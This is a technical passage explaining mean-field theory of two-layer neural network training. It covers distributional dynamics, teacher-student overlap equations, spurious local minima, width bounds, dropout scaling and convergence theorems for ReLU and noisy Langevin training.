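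A different distance would give a different flow. If we measured change by how much the density differs at each point, regardless of how far apart the points are, steepest descent could delete mass in one place and create it in another, which gradient descent on weights cannot do.

### Replacing 32,000 weights with a histogram

The equation for a density in 40 dimensions is far too expensive to solve on a grid. The two-cloud problem has a symmetry that makes it tractable. Rotating all inputs leaves both clouds unchanged, so if the weight vectors start out spread evenly over all directions, the distribution stays that way throughout training. Only the distribution $\bar\rho$ of their lengths r can change, and it obeys an equation in one variable:

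$$\partial_t\bar\rho_t(r)=\partial_r\left(\bar\rho_t(r)\,\partial_r\psi(r;\bar\rho_t)\right)$$

where ψ is Ψ written as a function of length. A list of neurons cannot use this shortcut, because no finite set of points in 40 dimensions looks the same after every rotation. Other problems allow similar reductions. For two-layer networks without a nonlinearity, *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (2026) follows only the second moments of the neuron distribution, whose equations are the same at finite and infinite width.

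When d is large, the loss takes a simple form too. Let q₊(r) be the average output of a neuron of length r, pointing in a random direction, on an input from the wide cloud, and let q₋(r) be the same for the narrow cloud. Then

$$R=\tfrac12\left(1-\langle q_+\rangle\right)^2+\tfrac12\left(1+\langle q_-\rangle\right)^2$$

with ⟨·⟩ for the average over the lengths in the population. Training has to bring ⟨q₊⟩ to 1 and ⟨q₋⟩ to −1.

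Mei and colleagues tested the one-variable equation against a real training run with Δ = 0.8, d = 40 and N = 800, a network of 32,000 weights. The weight vectors started with lengths close to 0.8. They ran stochastic gradient descent for ten million steps with a step size of one millionth, and drew histograms of the 800 lengths after a thousand, four million and ten million steps. To compute the prediction, they represented $\bar\rho$ by 400 point masses, moved these according to the equation, and repeated the calculation with 100 random starts. The predicted curves closely match the histograms at all three times.

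The comparison is visual and uses a single training run. But the prediction had no parameters to fit, and the match is close even though Mei and colleagues computed the prediction for infinite d and the run used only 40 dimensions.

At Δ = 0.8, the lengths spread out during training instead of settling on one value because, in the limit of large d, the loss can reach zero only if neurons have different lengths. If all neurons have the same length, the best loss in this limit is about 0.49, because any length that gives roughly the right output for the narrow cloud gives too high an output for the wide one, which is nine times as wide. With 24% of the neurons at length zero and 76% at length 5.7, the outputs are +1 and −1 and the loss is zero. Many other mixtures also give zero loss, and training may end at a different one.

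For smaller Δ, Mei and colleagues found numerically that the best distribution gives all weight vectors the same length. This holds for Δ up to about 0.42 when d = 40, and up to about 0.47 in the limit of large d. For Δ = 0.2, they replaced the 400 point masses with a single one, so that one number described the whole network. The loss calculated from that number's path closely matched the loss of the 32,000-weight network throughout training.

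The same paper proves that, for large enough d, training on this task brings a network whose width is at least a constant times d arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss, provided that the starting lengths have a bounded density and give a loss below 1 in the limit of large d. The number of examples needed is proportional to d and does not depend on N, whereas the estimate from the VC dimension rises with every added neuron. However, the theorem does not give the training time as a function of the desired accuracy, and the clouds are an unusually simple data distribution.

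In a harder version of the task, the two clouds differ in only 60 of 320 dimensions, so the network has to find the relevant ones. Mei and colleagues trained a network of 800 ReLU neurons on this task, with trainable biases and output weights. By symmetry, four numbers describe each neuron: its output weight, its bias, and the lengths of the parts of w inside and outside the 60 relevant dimensions. The loss has long flat stretches with drops in between, and the four-variable equation reproduces this pattern well for the first million steps.

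### A convex loss that can still trap training

The network's output is linear in ρ, and the squared error is a convex function of the output. The loss is therefore convex in ρ: for two distributions ρ₀ and ρ₁ and any fraction s,

$$R\left((1-s)\rho_0+s\rho_1\right)\le(1-s)R(\rho_0)+s\,R(\rho_1)$$

The loss therefore has no poor local minima along mixtures of distributions. If ρ₁ has a lower loss than ρ₀, replacing even a small share of ρ₀ with ρ₁ lowers the loss. This alone does not show that wide networks always train successfully.

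The conclusion does not follow, because gradient descent does not form mixtures. To replace 1% of ρ₀ with ρ₁, 1% of the neurons would have to vanish from their positions and reappear elsewhere. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) objects that parameters do not "teleport". Neurons move along continuous paths, so they cannot leave a region without crossing its edge. If the neurons form two separate clusters, the share in each stays fixed while the clusters remain apart, even if a different split would lower the loss.

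Training stops when ∇Ψ = 0 at every point where there are neurons, as *Barron Approximation and locally optimal weight densities for shallow neural networks* (2026) also proves for stationary distributions of bounded support. But a distribution is optimal only if its neurons sit where Ψ is lowest over the entire weight space. A stalled network can therefore be suboptimal because Ψ is lower in a region that contains no neurons. A neuron there would reduce the loss, but training doesn't move any neurons there because the gradient is zero at their current positions.

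Mei and colleagues used the theory to construct such a failure. For the two clouds, with Δ = 0.5, d = 320 and N = 800, they looked for an activation function σ that would make training get stuck at the all-zero network. A network whose weights are all zero gives the same output for every input, so it is useless as a classifier. Their stability theorem indicates that it attracts nearby networks if σ bends downward at zero. The modified σ therefore falls from −2.5 at t = 0 to −4 at t = 0.5, then rises to 7.5 at t = 1.5.

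They then trained the network from two starting distributions that differed only in scale. With initial lengths around 0.4, training reached a small loss. With initial lengths around 0.1, the weights shrank almost to zero and the network mislabeled half of the inputs, no better than guessing. The one-variable equation tracked both outcomes. They ran each start only once, but at this width and dimension the initial lengths hardly vary between runs.

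The large-d loss formula shows the trap. A network in which all weight vectors have length 2, spread over all directions, has a loss of about 0.02. We can get there from the all-zero network either by lengthening all the weight vectors together or by transferring a growing share of the neurons directly from length 0 to length 2.

| Part of the way | Loss if all neurons lengthen together | Loss if this share of neurons jumps |
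|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.25 | 7.25 |
| 5% | 7.99 | 6.55 |
| 10% | 8.43 | 5.88 |
| 20% | 6.77 | 4.65 |
| 50% | 1.84 | 1.83 |
| 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In the right-hand column, the loss falls from the start, as convexity requires. In the middle column, it first rises to a peak near length 0.2. Neurons that start at length 0.1 are below this peak and shrink back to zero, while those that start at 0.4 are already past it. The failed run should end with a loss close to 7.25, much worse than the loss of 1 for a network that always outputs zero.

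The path in the middle column is the shortest between the two networks in Wasserstein distance. If the loss were convex along all such paths, a property called geodesic convexity, it would help guarantee that training succeeds. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, explains why we cannot expect this property here. The pair term U is positive definite, so its contribution to the loss is never negative, which is enough for convexity along mixtures. Convexity along shortest paths would follow if V and U were convex functions of the weights, but common positive definite functions, such as the Gaussian kernel, are not. Proofs that training reaches the best network therefore need something more, such as a starting distribution that covers all directions or added noise.

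Both runs use the same architecture, width and data, so counting neurons or parameters cannot explain why one of them fails. A good set of weights exists in both, but whether training finds it depends only on the starting lengths. The distributional dynamics predicts which start will fail.

### Neurons trained one at a time

If a neuron responds to the others only through the network's output, it should be possible to train neurons separately against a fixed output and recover the same population. Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan tried this in a 2026 forum post, *Mean field sequence*. They first trained a wide two-layer network in the usual way on a task with two-dimensional inputs and unlimited data. The activation function was bounded, like the one in the two-cloud problem. Each hidden neuron has two input weights, so one can plot it as a dot in the plane. After training, the dots formed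 a cloverleaf.

They then froze this network and trained 2,048 new neurons independently, each from its own random start. Each neuron's training target was the difference between the correct output and the frozen network's output. Plotted together, the new neurons formed the same cloverleaf, and a network assembled from them had nearly the same loss as the original. As a control, Vaintrob and Greenspan repeated the procedure with a network closer to the lazy regime, whose neurons had not formed this pattern. The new neurons then did not line up with the frozen ones.

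By the end of training, each neuron in the original network contributed only a tiny amount to the output and was adjusted according to the difference between the correct output and what the network already produced. This makes it less strange than it may seem that neurons trained only on this leftover error add up to a network that performs the whole task.

The equation derived above does not guarantee this result on its own. If the frozen network fitted its task perfectly, the leftover error would be zero, Ψ would be flat, and a new neuron would stay where it started. Even with some error left, the original neurons moved through a landscape that changed during training, whereas the new ones moved only through the final one. The match is easier to explain if training includes noise, because the effect of a neuron's starting point then gradually disappears and its likely final position depends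 only on the final landscape. The same reasoning holds for Bayesian learning, the subject of much of the post, which draws networks at random with a preference for those that fit the data. Vaintrob and Greenspan leave the details of their training procedure to a later post, so it is unclear how far the result extends to ordinary gradient descent.

The 2,048 neurons in the experiment did not interact, yet they ended up spread among the leaves of the clover in the right proportions, because the frozen network's output carried all the information required. This result also bears on a common objection, that a theory of independent neurons cannot describe networks whose neurons work together. Vaintrob replies in another post, *generalization and infinite width* (2026), that the neurons are independent only once the overall structure of the network is given. Each neuron's position is then a separate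 random draw, but the structure can be complicated, and it determines which roles are available.

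## How wide a network must be for the description to hold

In the two-cloud task, the distributional dynamics matched a network of 800 neurons. The equation does not contain the width, so it cannot be used to determine whether 80 neurons would have been enough, or whether a longer run would have needed 80,000. A standard way to study this is to train a student network to copy a teacher, a fixed two-layer network with M neurons that supplies the desired output for each random input. A student with N ≥ M neurons has enough neurons to copy the teacher exactly, so any failure to do so comes from training.

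One way to make the problem tractable is to keep N fixed, at 4 or 17 for example, and let the input dimension d grow. The other is to let N grow, as in the mean-field limit.

### Fixed width: following the overlaps

Suppose that the student computes the sum of σ(w_i·x) over its N neurons, the teacher computes the sum of σ(v_m·x) over its M neurons, and the inputs x are standard Gaussian. The student then depends on x only through the N numbers w_i·x, and the teacher only through the M numbers v_m·x. Together these numbers follow a joint Gaussian distribution, which is completely determined by the inner products, or overlaps, between the weight vectors:

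$$Q_{ij}=w_i\cdot w_j,\qquad R_{im}=w_i\cdot v_m$$

and the fixed overlaps among the teacher's own neurons. The expected loss is therefore a function of the overlaps alone. With 17 neurons on each side, 442 numbers describe the student, whether it has 784 inputs or a million.

The overlaps also determine how they themselves change during training. Let e be the teacher's output minus the student's. If each example is used once, with learning rate η/d, and one unit of time stands for d examples, then for large d

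$$\frac{\mathrm{d}R_{im}}{\mathrm{d}t}=\eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[e\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x)\,(v_m\cdot x)\right]$$

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}Q_{ij}}{\mathrm{d}t}=\eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[e\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x)(w_j\cdot x)+e\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x)(w_i\cdot x)\right]+\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^2\sigma'(w_i\cdot x)\sigma'(w_j\cdot x)\right]$$

The η² term comes from the randomness of single examples, and it disappears when the learning rate is small.

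Physicists including Saad and Solla derived these equations heuristically in the 1990s. In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) proved them for smooth, bounded activation functions. Over a training time T, the overlaps of a real network differ from the solution by at most C(T)/√d on average. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) note in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* that the corresponding equations for ReLU networks trained by gradient flow on the expected loss are exact in every dimension.

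In Goldt and colleagues' experiments with sigmoidal neurons, the loss falls, then stays on a long plateau during which every student neuron overlaps about equally with every teacher neuron. This symmetry then breaks, each student neuron aligns with one teacher neuron, and the loss drops sharply. The equations closely reproduce this behavior for single training runs with 784 inputs and a four-neuron teacher.

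### Traps in narrow students

ReLU students do not always get that far. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, trained students on teachers whose weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. They ran gradient descent on the exact expected loss from 1,000 random starts for each combination of widths, up to 20 neurons. Many runs ended at spurious local minima, points where every small change of the weights raises the loss although a perfect copy exists elsewhere. The shares of such runs were:

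| Teacher neurons | Student of same width | One extra neuron | Two extra neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none | none |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none |

These runs are not just slow, because Safran and Shamir proved that a true local minimum lies within two millionths of each end point. They did this by using exact arithmetic to bound the gradient and curvature.

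In the smallest example, the student and teacher networks have six neurons each, and gradient descent gets stuck at a loss of 0.025, about 2.5% of the loss of the best constant output. Five student neurons each nearly match a different teacher neuron. The sixth points away from the remaining teacher neuron, with a component of −0.60 along its direction, while the other five each have a component of 0.31 along it.

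Huang and colleagues found the same pattern throughout and classified the traps by how many student neurons point the wrong way. The correctly aligned neurons compensate for the misaligned ones, and this cancels the gradient that would otherwise turn them around. The identity

$$\max(0,t)=\tfrac12|t|+\tfrac12 t$$

explains why the compensation works so well. Reversing a neuron's weight vector leaves the first part unchanged and flips the sign of the second. A reversed neuron's error is therefore a linear function of x, which the other neurons can largely cancel by leaning slightly.

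Huang and colleagues report that, for a 17-neuron teacher and 10,000 random starts, 13% of runs reach the perfect copy with 17 student neurons, 59% with 18 and 99.6% with 19. Another table in the paper gives 77.5% for 19 neurons, so the last figure is uncertain. The extra neuron helps because it can grow in directions that were not available before. The share of runs that ended with exactly one misaligned neuron fell from 27.5% with 17 neurons to zero with 18. Traps with two or more misaligned neurons remained, and some of them do not come from adding an idle neuron to a narrower trapped student. Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, had already proved that added neurons can turn symmetric spurious minima into saddle points, from which the loss can still decrease, and that less symmetric minima require more neurons.

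Widening the student does not always remove spurious local minima. In *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) construct a teacher with three neurons and two inputs and prove that a spurious local minimum exists at every student width from three upward. Adding a linear term b·x to both student and teacher helps. The student learns its own b, so this term can absorb the linear error of a reversed neuron. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that no spurious minima with non-negative output weights then remain, provided that the teacher's output weights are positive, its weight vectors lie in a plane and the student is at least as wide as the teacher.

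The counterexample proves that the trap exists but does not establish how often training from random weights ends there. For teachers with two inputs, Zimmermann and colleagues show that any stationary point with positive output weights has at most twice as many distinct neuron directions as the teacher has neurons. The neurons of a 10,000-neuron student stuck in this trap would therefore point in at most six directions, although its random starting weights pointed in thousands.

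### Growing width: pairing each neuron with an ideal twin

When N is large enough, describing the network by its overlaps takes more numbers than listing its weights. A student with 10,000 neurons and 784 inputs has 7.84 million input weights but about 50 million overlaps between its own neurons. The mean-field description replaces the overlaps with a density, and the task is to bound the resulting error. The network's output is again multiplied by 1/N.

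The standard proof introduces a second, ideal population of neurons alongside the real one. *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2019) gives the following version for fixed output weights.

1. Draw N starting points independently from the distribution ρ₀. Place a real neuron and an ideal twin at each point.
2. Let each real neuron move with velocity −∇Ψ(w_i; ρ̂_t), where ρ̂_t is the distribution of the N real neurons. Let each twin move with velocity −∇Ψ(w̄_i; ρ_t), where ρ_t solves the distributional dynamics. The twins do not influence one another, so they remain exactly independent, and each has distribution ρ_t at time t.
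3. Compare the two velocities. Even if all the real neurons still coincided with their twins, the velocities would differ, because N samples represent ρ_t imperfectly. The difference is an average of N nearly independent terms with mean close to zero, so it has size δ, of order 1/√N apart from a logarithmic factor.
4. Let Δ(t) be the largest distance between any neuron and its twin so far. If ∇Ψ changes smoothly with the weights, displacements of up to Δ change the velocities by at most KΔ, for some constant K. Together with the sampling error, this gives

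$$\frac{\mathrm{d}\Delta}{\mathrm{d}t}\le K\Delta+\delta$$

5. Since Δ starts at zero, Grönwall's inequality, the standard tool for such estimates, gives

$$\Delta(T)\le\frac{\delta}{K}\left(e^{KT}-1\right)$$

6. The difference in loss is at most a constant times Δ, plus another sampling error of order 1/√N. Two further comparisons, from gradient flow to finite steps and from the full gradient to single examples, add errors that shrink with the step size.

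Neurons that constantly interact therefore stay close to neurons that never interact. This is called propagation of chaos, where "chaos" is an old term for statistical independence. Similar arguments apply to residual networks, which a later section covers.

### The bounds at 100 and 10,000 neurons

The first explicit bound of this kind appeared in Mei and colleagues' 2018 paper. If D is the number of parameters per neuron and ε the step size, the difference between the real and the predicted loss up to time T is, apart from logarithmic terms, at most of order

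$$e^{CT}\sqrt{D}\,\max\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt N},\sqrt\varepsilon\right)$$

This requires N to be much larger than D. For 784-pixel images, D is 786, so √(D/N) is 2.8 for 100 neurons and 0.28 for 10,000. The bound therefore gives no useful guarantee for the 100-neuron network, even after very short training.

The 2019 paper removes D from the term that depends on width because, as in step 3, the average of N independent vectors of bounded length has an error of order 1/√N in any number of dimensions. D remains only in the condition on the step size, which still has to be much smaller than 1/D. When the clouds in the two-cloud task differ in only some dimensions, the required width falls from a multiple of d to a constant.

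Neither paper removes the exponential growth with training time, and in the 2019 paper the exponent worsens from KT to KT³ if the output weights are trained too. The following table shows the bound from step 5 with K = 1 and δ = 1/√N, ignoring the logarithm:

| Training time T | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2,200 | 220 |

To keep the bound below 0.1, training must stop by T = 0.7 with 100 neurons and by T = 2.4 with 10,000. Each further hundredfold increase in width adds about 2.3 units of training time. Mei and colleagues' own experiment on the two clouds ran to T = 10 with 800 neurons. The bound there is about 780, yet the predicted curves matched the histograms.

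So the bound can be extremely pessimistic, but Mei and colleagues doubt that anyone can improve it in general, because their assumptions allow unstable training. In the failure they constructed for the two clouds, for example, a tiny sampling error near the peak in the loss can determine which way the population moves.

### The size of typical fluctuations

A bound covers the worst case, while central limit theorems describe the typical deviation. Before training, the network's output on a given input is an average of N independent terms, so its deviation from the infinite-width output is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of a single neuron's contribution. With s = 1, about 95% of random starts fall within 0.2 of the infinite-width output at N = 100, and within 0.02 at N = 10,000. Under a central limit theorem for training, the deviation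 multiplied by √N still has a limit at later times. The size of the deviation then depends on the task, but at any fixed time the typical deviation at N = 10,000 is still about a tenth of that at N = 100, provided that both networks are wide enough for the theorem to be accurate.

Whether the deviation stays small over long training depends on how the gaps between neurons and their twins evolve. Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, write the gaps as a single vector Δ, which approximately obeys

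$$\frac{\mathrm{d}\Delta}{\mathrm{d}t}=D_t\Delta-H_t\Delta+\text{sampling error}$$

The matrix D_t holds the local curvature of Ψ, with its sign reversed, at each neuron's position. It amplifies a neuron's gap when the neuron passes through a region where Ψ curves downward. The matrix H_t describes how the neurons react to one another's displacements. It always damps the gaps as a whole, because if the displacements shift the output, the resulting error pushes the neurons back. The simple estimate in step 5 bounds both effects by KΔ and so treats the damping as amplification.

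Glasgow and Bruna report that in 2020 Chen and colleagues showed that these fluctuations stay controlled for unlimited training time if the loss decays fast enough. That result takes the width to infinity before the training time, so it does not guarantee that a network of 10,000 neurons stays close to the limit forever.

### Bounds for longer training

Many problems require long training runs. A network that has to find one relevant direction among d may need a training time that grows like a power of d, and e^{KT} neurons would then be far too many. Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, proved that a number of neurons polynomial in d and T can be enough. They again study a student and teacher, but with a wide student. Their main conditions are that Ψ is strongly convex near the teacher's neurons, and that a small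 displacement of one neuron has little effect on the others on average. They verify these conditions for a class of targets that depend on a single direction. For these targets, the amplifying curvature at a neuron's position is large only while the neuron is moving quickly, so the gaps have little time to grow.

The 2026 paper by Glasgow and Bruna covers unlimited training time, using the fact that Ψ contains the network's current error. As the error shrinks, so does the curvature D_t that amplifies the gaps. The total amplification then depends on the integral of √𝓛_t over training, where 𝓛_t is the loss of the infinitely wide network above its minimum, and this integral is finite if the loss falls faster than 1/t². If the loss falls like t^(−c) and the integral is at most of order log d, the mean squared difference between the two networks' outputs is at most

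$$\mathrm{poly}(d)\;N^{-\min(1,\,c/6)}$$

at all times. For c = 3, going from 100 neurons to 10,000 lowers the bound by a factor of 10. For c = 6 or more, it falls by a factor of 100, the same rate as for the initial sampling error.

To apply this theorem, you have to know how fast the infinitely wide network learns, which is usually hard to prove. Glasgow and Bruna observed fast enough decay in many of their synthetic examples when the target was smooth enough. Adding noise to training can also give bounds for all times, and the next section explains why.

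### Seventeen neurons or eighteen

The growing-width analysis cannot explain why adding an 18th neuron raises a student's success rate from 13% to 59%. Its equation is the same for 17 and 18 neurons, and its error, of order 1/√N with an unknown constant, is far too coarse to distinguish them. Huang and colleagues criticize the mean-field convergence theorems for giving little guidance on how wide a network must be before its loss landscape becomes harmless.

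The overlap equations can also give the cost of surplus neurons. Goldt and colleagues added random noise to the teacher's outputs and trained only the input weights of a sigmoidal student. For a small learning rate η and noise of variance s², the student's final error is about

$$\frac{s^2\eta}{2\pi}\left(N-M+\frac{M}{\sqrt3}\right)$$

The N − M surplus student neurons have no teacher neurons to match, but they still respond to the noise. With a four-neuron teacher, doubling the student from four neurons to eight makes the final error 2.7 times as large. If the output weights are also trained, larger sigmoidal students do better, apparently because several student neurons together reproduce one teacher neuron and average out the noise. The mean-field limit misses the extra error from surplus neurons because it takes the step size to zero, which removes that error.

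In return, the mean-field analysis does not require Gaussian inputs or a teacher with a known number of neurons, and its error bounds hold for any data that meet the smoothness conditions. It can also guarantee success from a class of starting distributions, as in the two-cloud task. The overlap equations give no such guarantee for narrow students, and Safran and Shamir's experiments show that such a guarantee would be false.

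### Dropout in a wide network

The mean-field analysis can also show which details of training still matter in very wide networks. One such detail is dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off neurons at each training step. Each neuron stays active with probability q, the keep rate, and the outputs of the active neurons are multiplied by 1/q to preserve the average. Researchers have usually explained its benefit as a penalty on large neuron outputs. For a squared loss with a factor of 1/2, the average effect of dropout on the loss is to add

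$$\frac{1-q}{2qN}\times\text{(average squared output of a neuron)}$$

At q = 1/2, the factor in front is 0.005 for 100 neurons and 0.00005 for 10,000. For any fixed keep rate, the penalty therefore shrinks toward zero as the network widens.

Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025), in *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, worked out what happens when the keep rate q and the learning rate change with the width N. The step size τ is the learning rate without the factor N that the mean-field limit requires. The outcome depends on two quantities: qN, the average number of active neurons per step, and τ/q, the average training time between two updates of the same neuron.

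| As N grows | Effect of dropout in the limit |
|---|---|
| τ and τ/q go to zero, qN grows without bound | None |
| τ and τ/q go to zero, qN stays finite | Penalty on neuron outputs |
| τ goes to zero, τ/q stays finite, qN grows without bound | Neurons update at random times |
| τ and q stay fixed | At each step, a neuron updates with probability q |

In the last two cases, so many neurons are active at each step that the network's output no longer fluctuates. Each neuron still either stays put or moves by a step multiplied by 1/q, so dropout adds noise to the timing of updates but no penalty. In another case, the critical one, τ and q both shrink like 1/N.

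To keep the penalty at N = 10,000, one could leave ten neurons active per step, a keep rate of 0.001. The step size would then have to be well below 0.001, so each unit of training time would take far more than a thousand steps. Chizat and colleagues consider such learning rates impractical and point out that adding the penalty directly to the loss achieves the same effect with less computation.

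## When training provably reaches the best network: ReLU networks and noisy training

The bounds in the previous section show how closely a wide network follows the distributional dynamics, but not where those dynamics lead. In the two-cloud task, an unlucky combination of activation function and starting lengths produced a useless network. Two lines of theory give conditions under which a two-layer network avoids this. One, by Chizat and Bach, relies on a scaling property of ReLU neurons and a starting distribution that covers every direction. The other adds random noise to the weights, so that no region of weight space stays empty for long.

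### Stalled and optimal networks

Let θ = (a, w, b) stand for all the weights of one neuron. If every weight of a ReLU neuron doubles, its contribution a·max(0, w·x + b) becomes four times as large. In general, multiplying θ by a positive number c multiplies the contribution by c². The landscape on which the neurons move,

$$\Psi(\theta;\rho)=-\mathbb{E}\left[(y-f(x;\rho))\,a\,\sigma(w\cdot x+b)\right]$$

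is linear in this contribution, so it scales in the same way: Ψ(cθ) = c²Ψ(θ). Mathematicians call this property homogeneity of degree 2. Along any ray from the origin, Ψ is a parabola that starts at zero, and its value at distance 1 determines whether it rises, falls or stays flat.

A distribution is stationary if ∇Ψ = 0 at every neuron. Away from the origin, such a parabola has zero slope only if it is flat, so Ψ = 0 at every neuron of a stationary distribution. But a stationary distribution may not minimize the loss. Chizat and Bach prove that a distribution minimizes the loss exactly when Ψ is zero at its neurons and nonnegative everywhere else.

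To see why, replace a small share s of ρ with neurons from another distribution ν. Half the squared error then changes at the initial rate

$$\int\Psi\,\mathrm{d}\nu-\int\Psi\,\mathrm{d}\rho$$

per unit of s. The second integral is zero. If Ψ is nowhere negative, no replacement lowers the loss at first, and because the loss is convex along mixtures, none lowers it later either. If Ψ is negative in some direction, a few neurons there would help.

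The simplest stalled network has all its weights at zero. None of its neurons move, but if any neuron could reduce the error, Ψ is negative in some direction.

### How a full population escapes

Suppose training comes close to a stalled distribution for which Ψ = −h at distance 1 in some direction. Chizat and Bach show that neurons already pointing that way end the stall:

1. By continuity, Ψ is below −h/2 at distance 1 throughout a cone of directions around the best one.
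2. Neurons move downhill, and Ψ rises toward the edge of the cone, so no neuron inside can leave.
3. Homogeneity implies θ·∇Ψ = 2Ψ. A neuron in the cone therefore grows according to

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{\mathrm{d}t}=-2\,\theta\cdot\nabla\Psi=-4\Psi(\theta)\ge 2h\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

4. The neuron's contribution to the output is proportional to ‖θ‖², so it grows at least as fast as e^(2ht). Eventually the neurons in the cone change the output so much that the network is no longer near the stalled distribution.

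With h = 0.2, a cone that holds one neuron in a million needs at most about 35 units of time to catch up with the rest of the network, but an empty cone never catches up. The theorem therefore needs a starting distribution in which every continuous path from near the origin to far away passes through neurons. Neurons covering a whole sphere in weight space meet this condition, but covering it takes infinitely many of them. Training preserves the condition. It can stretch and dent the sphere but cannot tear it, because neighboring neurons move together and the origin stays fixed.

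The traps that Zimmermann and colleagues found at every finite width do not contradict the theorem, since a finite number of neurons always leaves some directions empty. Training failed in the two-cloud task even though the weight vectors pointed in all directions, because short neurons shrank whichever way they pointed. But that network had no output weights, and its activation function did not scale like a ReLU.

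For bounded activation functions such as the sigmoid, only the output weight a scales a neuron's contribution. A useful neuron then grows linearly in time instead of exponentially. Chizat and Bach prove a similar theorem for this case when the output weights start at zero and the input weights cover the whole space.

### A conditional theorem

According to the theorem, if the distribution of neurons converges during training, its limit is a global minimizer of the loss. The theorem also covers finite networks whose initial distribution of neurons approaches the required one as width increases. Their loss approaches the minimum as width and training time both go to infinity, regardless of which grows faster.

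The result assumes that training converges. The escape argument shows that the population of neurons cannot settle at a suboptimal stationary point, but in principle it might drift from one such point to another forever. Chizat and Bach consider this unlikely but could not rule it out.

The theorem also gives neither a rate nor a sufficient width. In 100 dimensions, a cone that extends 30 degrees around its axis contains about 7 × 10⁻³² of all directions. At the growth rate used above, an infinite population of neurons would escape through this cone within about 180 units of time, but a finite network would need on the order of 10³¹ neurons to have even one in the cone at the start. This estimate is pessimistic because neurons outside the cone may drift into it, but the theorem gives no better one. Chizat and Bach describe their theorem as a consistency principle for a method already in common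 use. Seven years later, *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (Peyré, 2025) still lists the required number of neurons as the main open problem.

The 2018 theorem does not strictly cover ordinary ReLU networks. When a neuron's input weights w and bias b all reach zero while its output weight a does not, the gradient jumps and the flow is undefined. Chizat and Bach avoid this by replacing each input weight with its signed square and fixing the output weights at 1 or −1. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-Layer ReLU-Networks* (Wojtowytsch, 2020) shows that this change is unnecessary if the network is initialized suitably. Gradient flow changes a² and ‖w‖² + b² at the same rate, −2Ψ, so their difference stays constant. If every neuron starts with a² no larger than ‖w‖² + b², none can reach the points where the gradient jumps.

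Wojtowytsch also weakens the convergence assumption by requiring only the landscape Ψ to converge, not the distribution of neurons. If the initial neurons cover all directions, the loss converges to its lowest possible value exactly when Ψ converges to a single limit. This holds even if no distribution of neurons attains that value, in which case the weights may grow without bound.

The proof uses a limit on how far neurons can travel. In time t, their mean squared displacement is at most t times the drop in half the squared error. If S(t) is the average of ‖θ‖² over all neurons and R₀ is half the squared error at the start, this gives

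$$S(t)\le 2S(0)+2R_0\,t$$

If Ψ converged to a limit that was negative somewhere, the neurons there would grow exponentially and exceed this linear bound, so the limit must be zero everywhere.

The proof assumes that the inputs do not cluster on or near planes, so it does not cover training on a finite list of examples. It also needs a technical condition on the edge of the region where Ψ is negative, to keep neurons from leaving that region. Wojtowytsch shows that this condition holds in dimension two but can fail in dimensions eight and higher.

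### A test against an easier method

A much simpler method has the same guarantee at infinite width. It spreads neurons over the whole weight space, freezes their input weights, and fits only the output weights. Fitting them is a convex problem, so it has no bad local minima. The theorem alone therefore gives no reason to prefer training all the weights.

Chizat and Bach therefore compared the two methods at finite width. The inputs had 100 dimensions, and a teacher network with 20 randomly chosen neurons generated the outputs. They ran one version with ReLU neurons and one with sigmoids, using fresh examples at every step. When they trained all the weights, student networks with slightly more than 20 neurons reached the minimum to within the accuracy of the optimization. Fitting only the output weights did far worse, and the number of neurons that method requires must grow exponentially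 with the dimension. In a smaller example with a four-neuron ReLU teacher, training all the weights failed with 5 neurons and succeeded with 10 and with 100.

The starting distribution matters even at such small widths. Chizat and Bach showed this on a related problem, in which particles with a position and a height have to reconstruct five spikes from a blurred signal:

| Starting heights | Outcome |
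|---|---|
| All 0 | Success with more than 7 particles |
| Half +1, half −1 | Success with 10 |
| All +1 | Failure with 15, success with 30 |

In the failed run, a particle with negative height could have ended the stall. But particles with positive heights tend to slide away from the positions where a particle with negative height would help. Only a particle near the top of a ridge in the landscape stays there long enough for its height to pass through zero.

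The theorem requires infinite width, but these experiments suggest that typical problems need far less. The experiments used synthetic targets that a small network could represent exactly, so they do not show how many neurons other targets need.

### Adding noise to the weights

The other way to keep regions from staying empty is to move every neuron at random. At each step of length τ, noisy gradient descent changes the weights by

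$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i-\tau\,\nabla\!\left[\Psi(\theta_i;\rho)+\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert\theta_i\rVert^2\right]+\sqrt{2\lambda\tau}\;\xi_i$$

where ξ_i is a fresh vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The term with β is weight decay, a common penalty that pulls weights toward zero and here keeps the noise from spreading them without limit. The noise level λ is also known as the temperature. At infinite width, this becomes mean-field Langevin dynamics, after the physicist Paul Langevin's description of a particle jostled by a fluid:

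$$\partial_t\rho_t(\theta)=\lambda\,\Delta\rho_t(\theta)+\nabla\cdot\left(\rho_t(\theta)\,\nabla U(\theta;\rho_t)\right),\qquad U=\Psi+\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The new term λΔρ is the diffusion term from the heat equation. The noise differs from that in ordinary stochastic gradient descent, where the size and direction of the noise depend on the data and the current weights.

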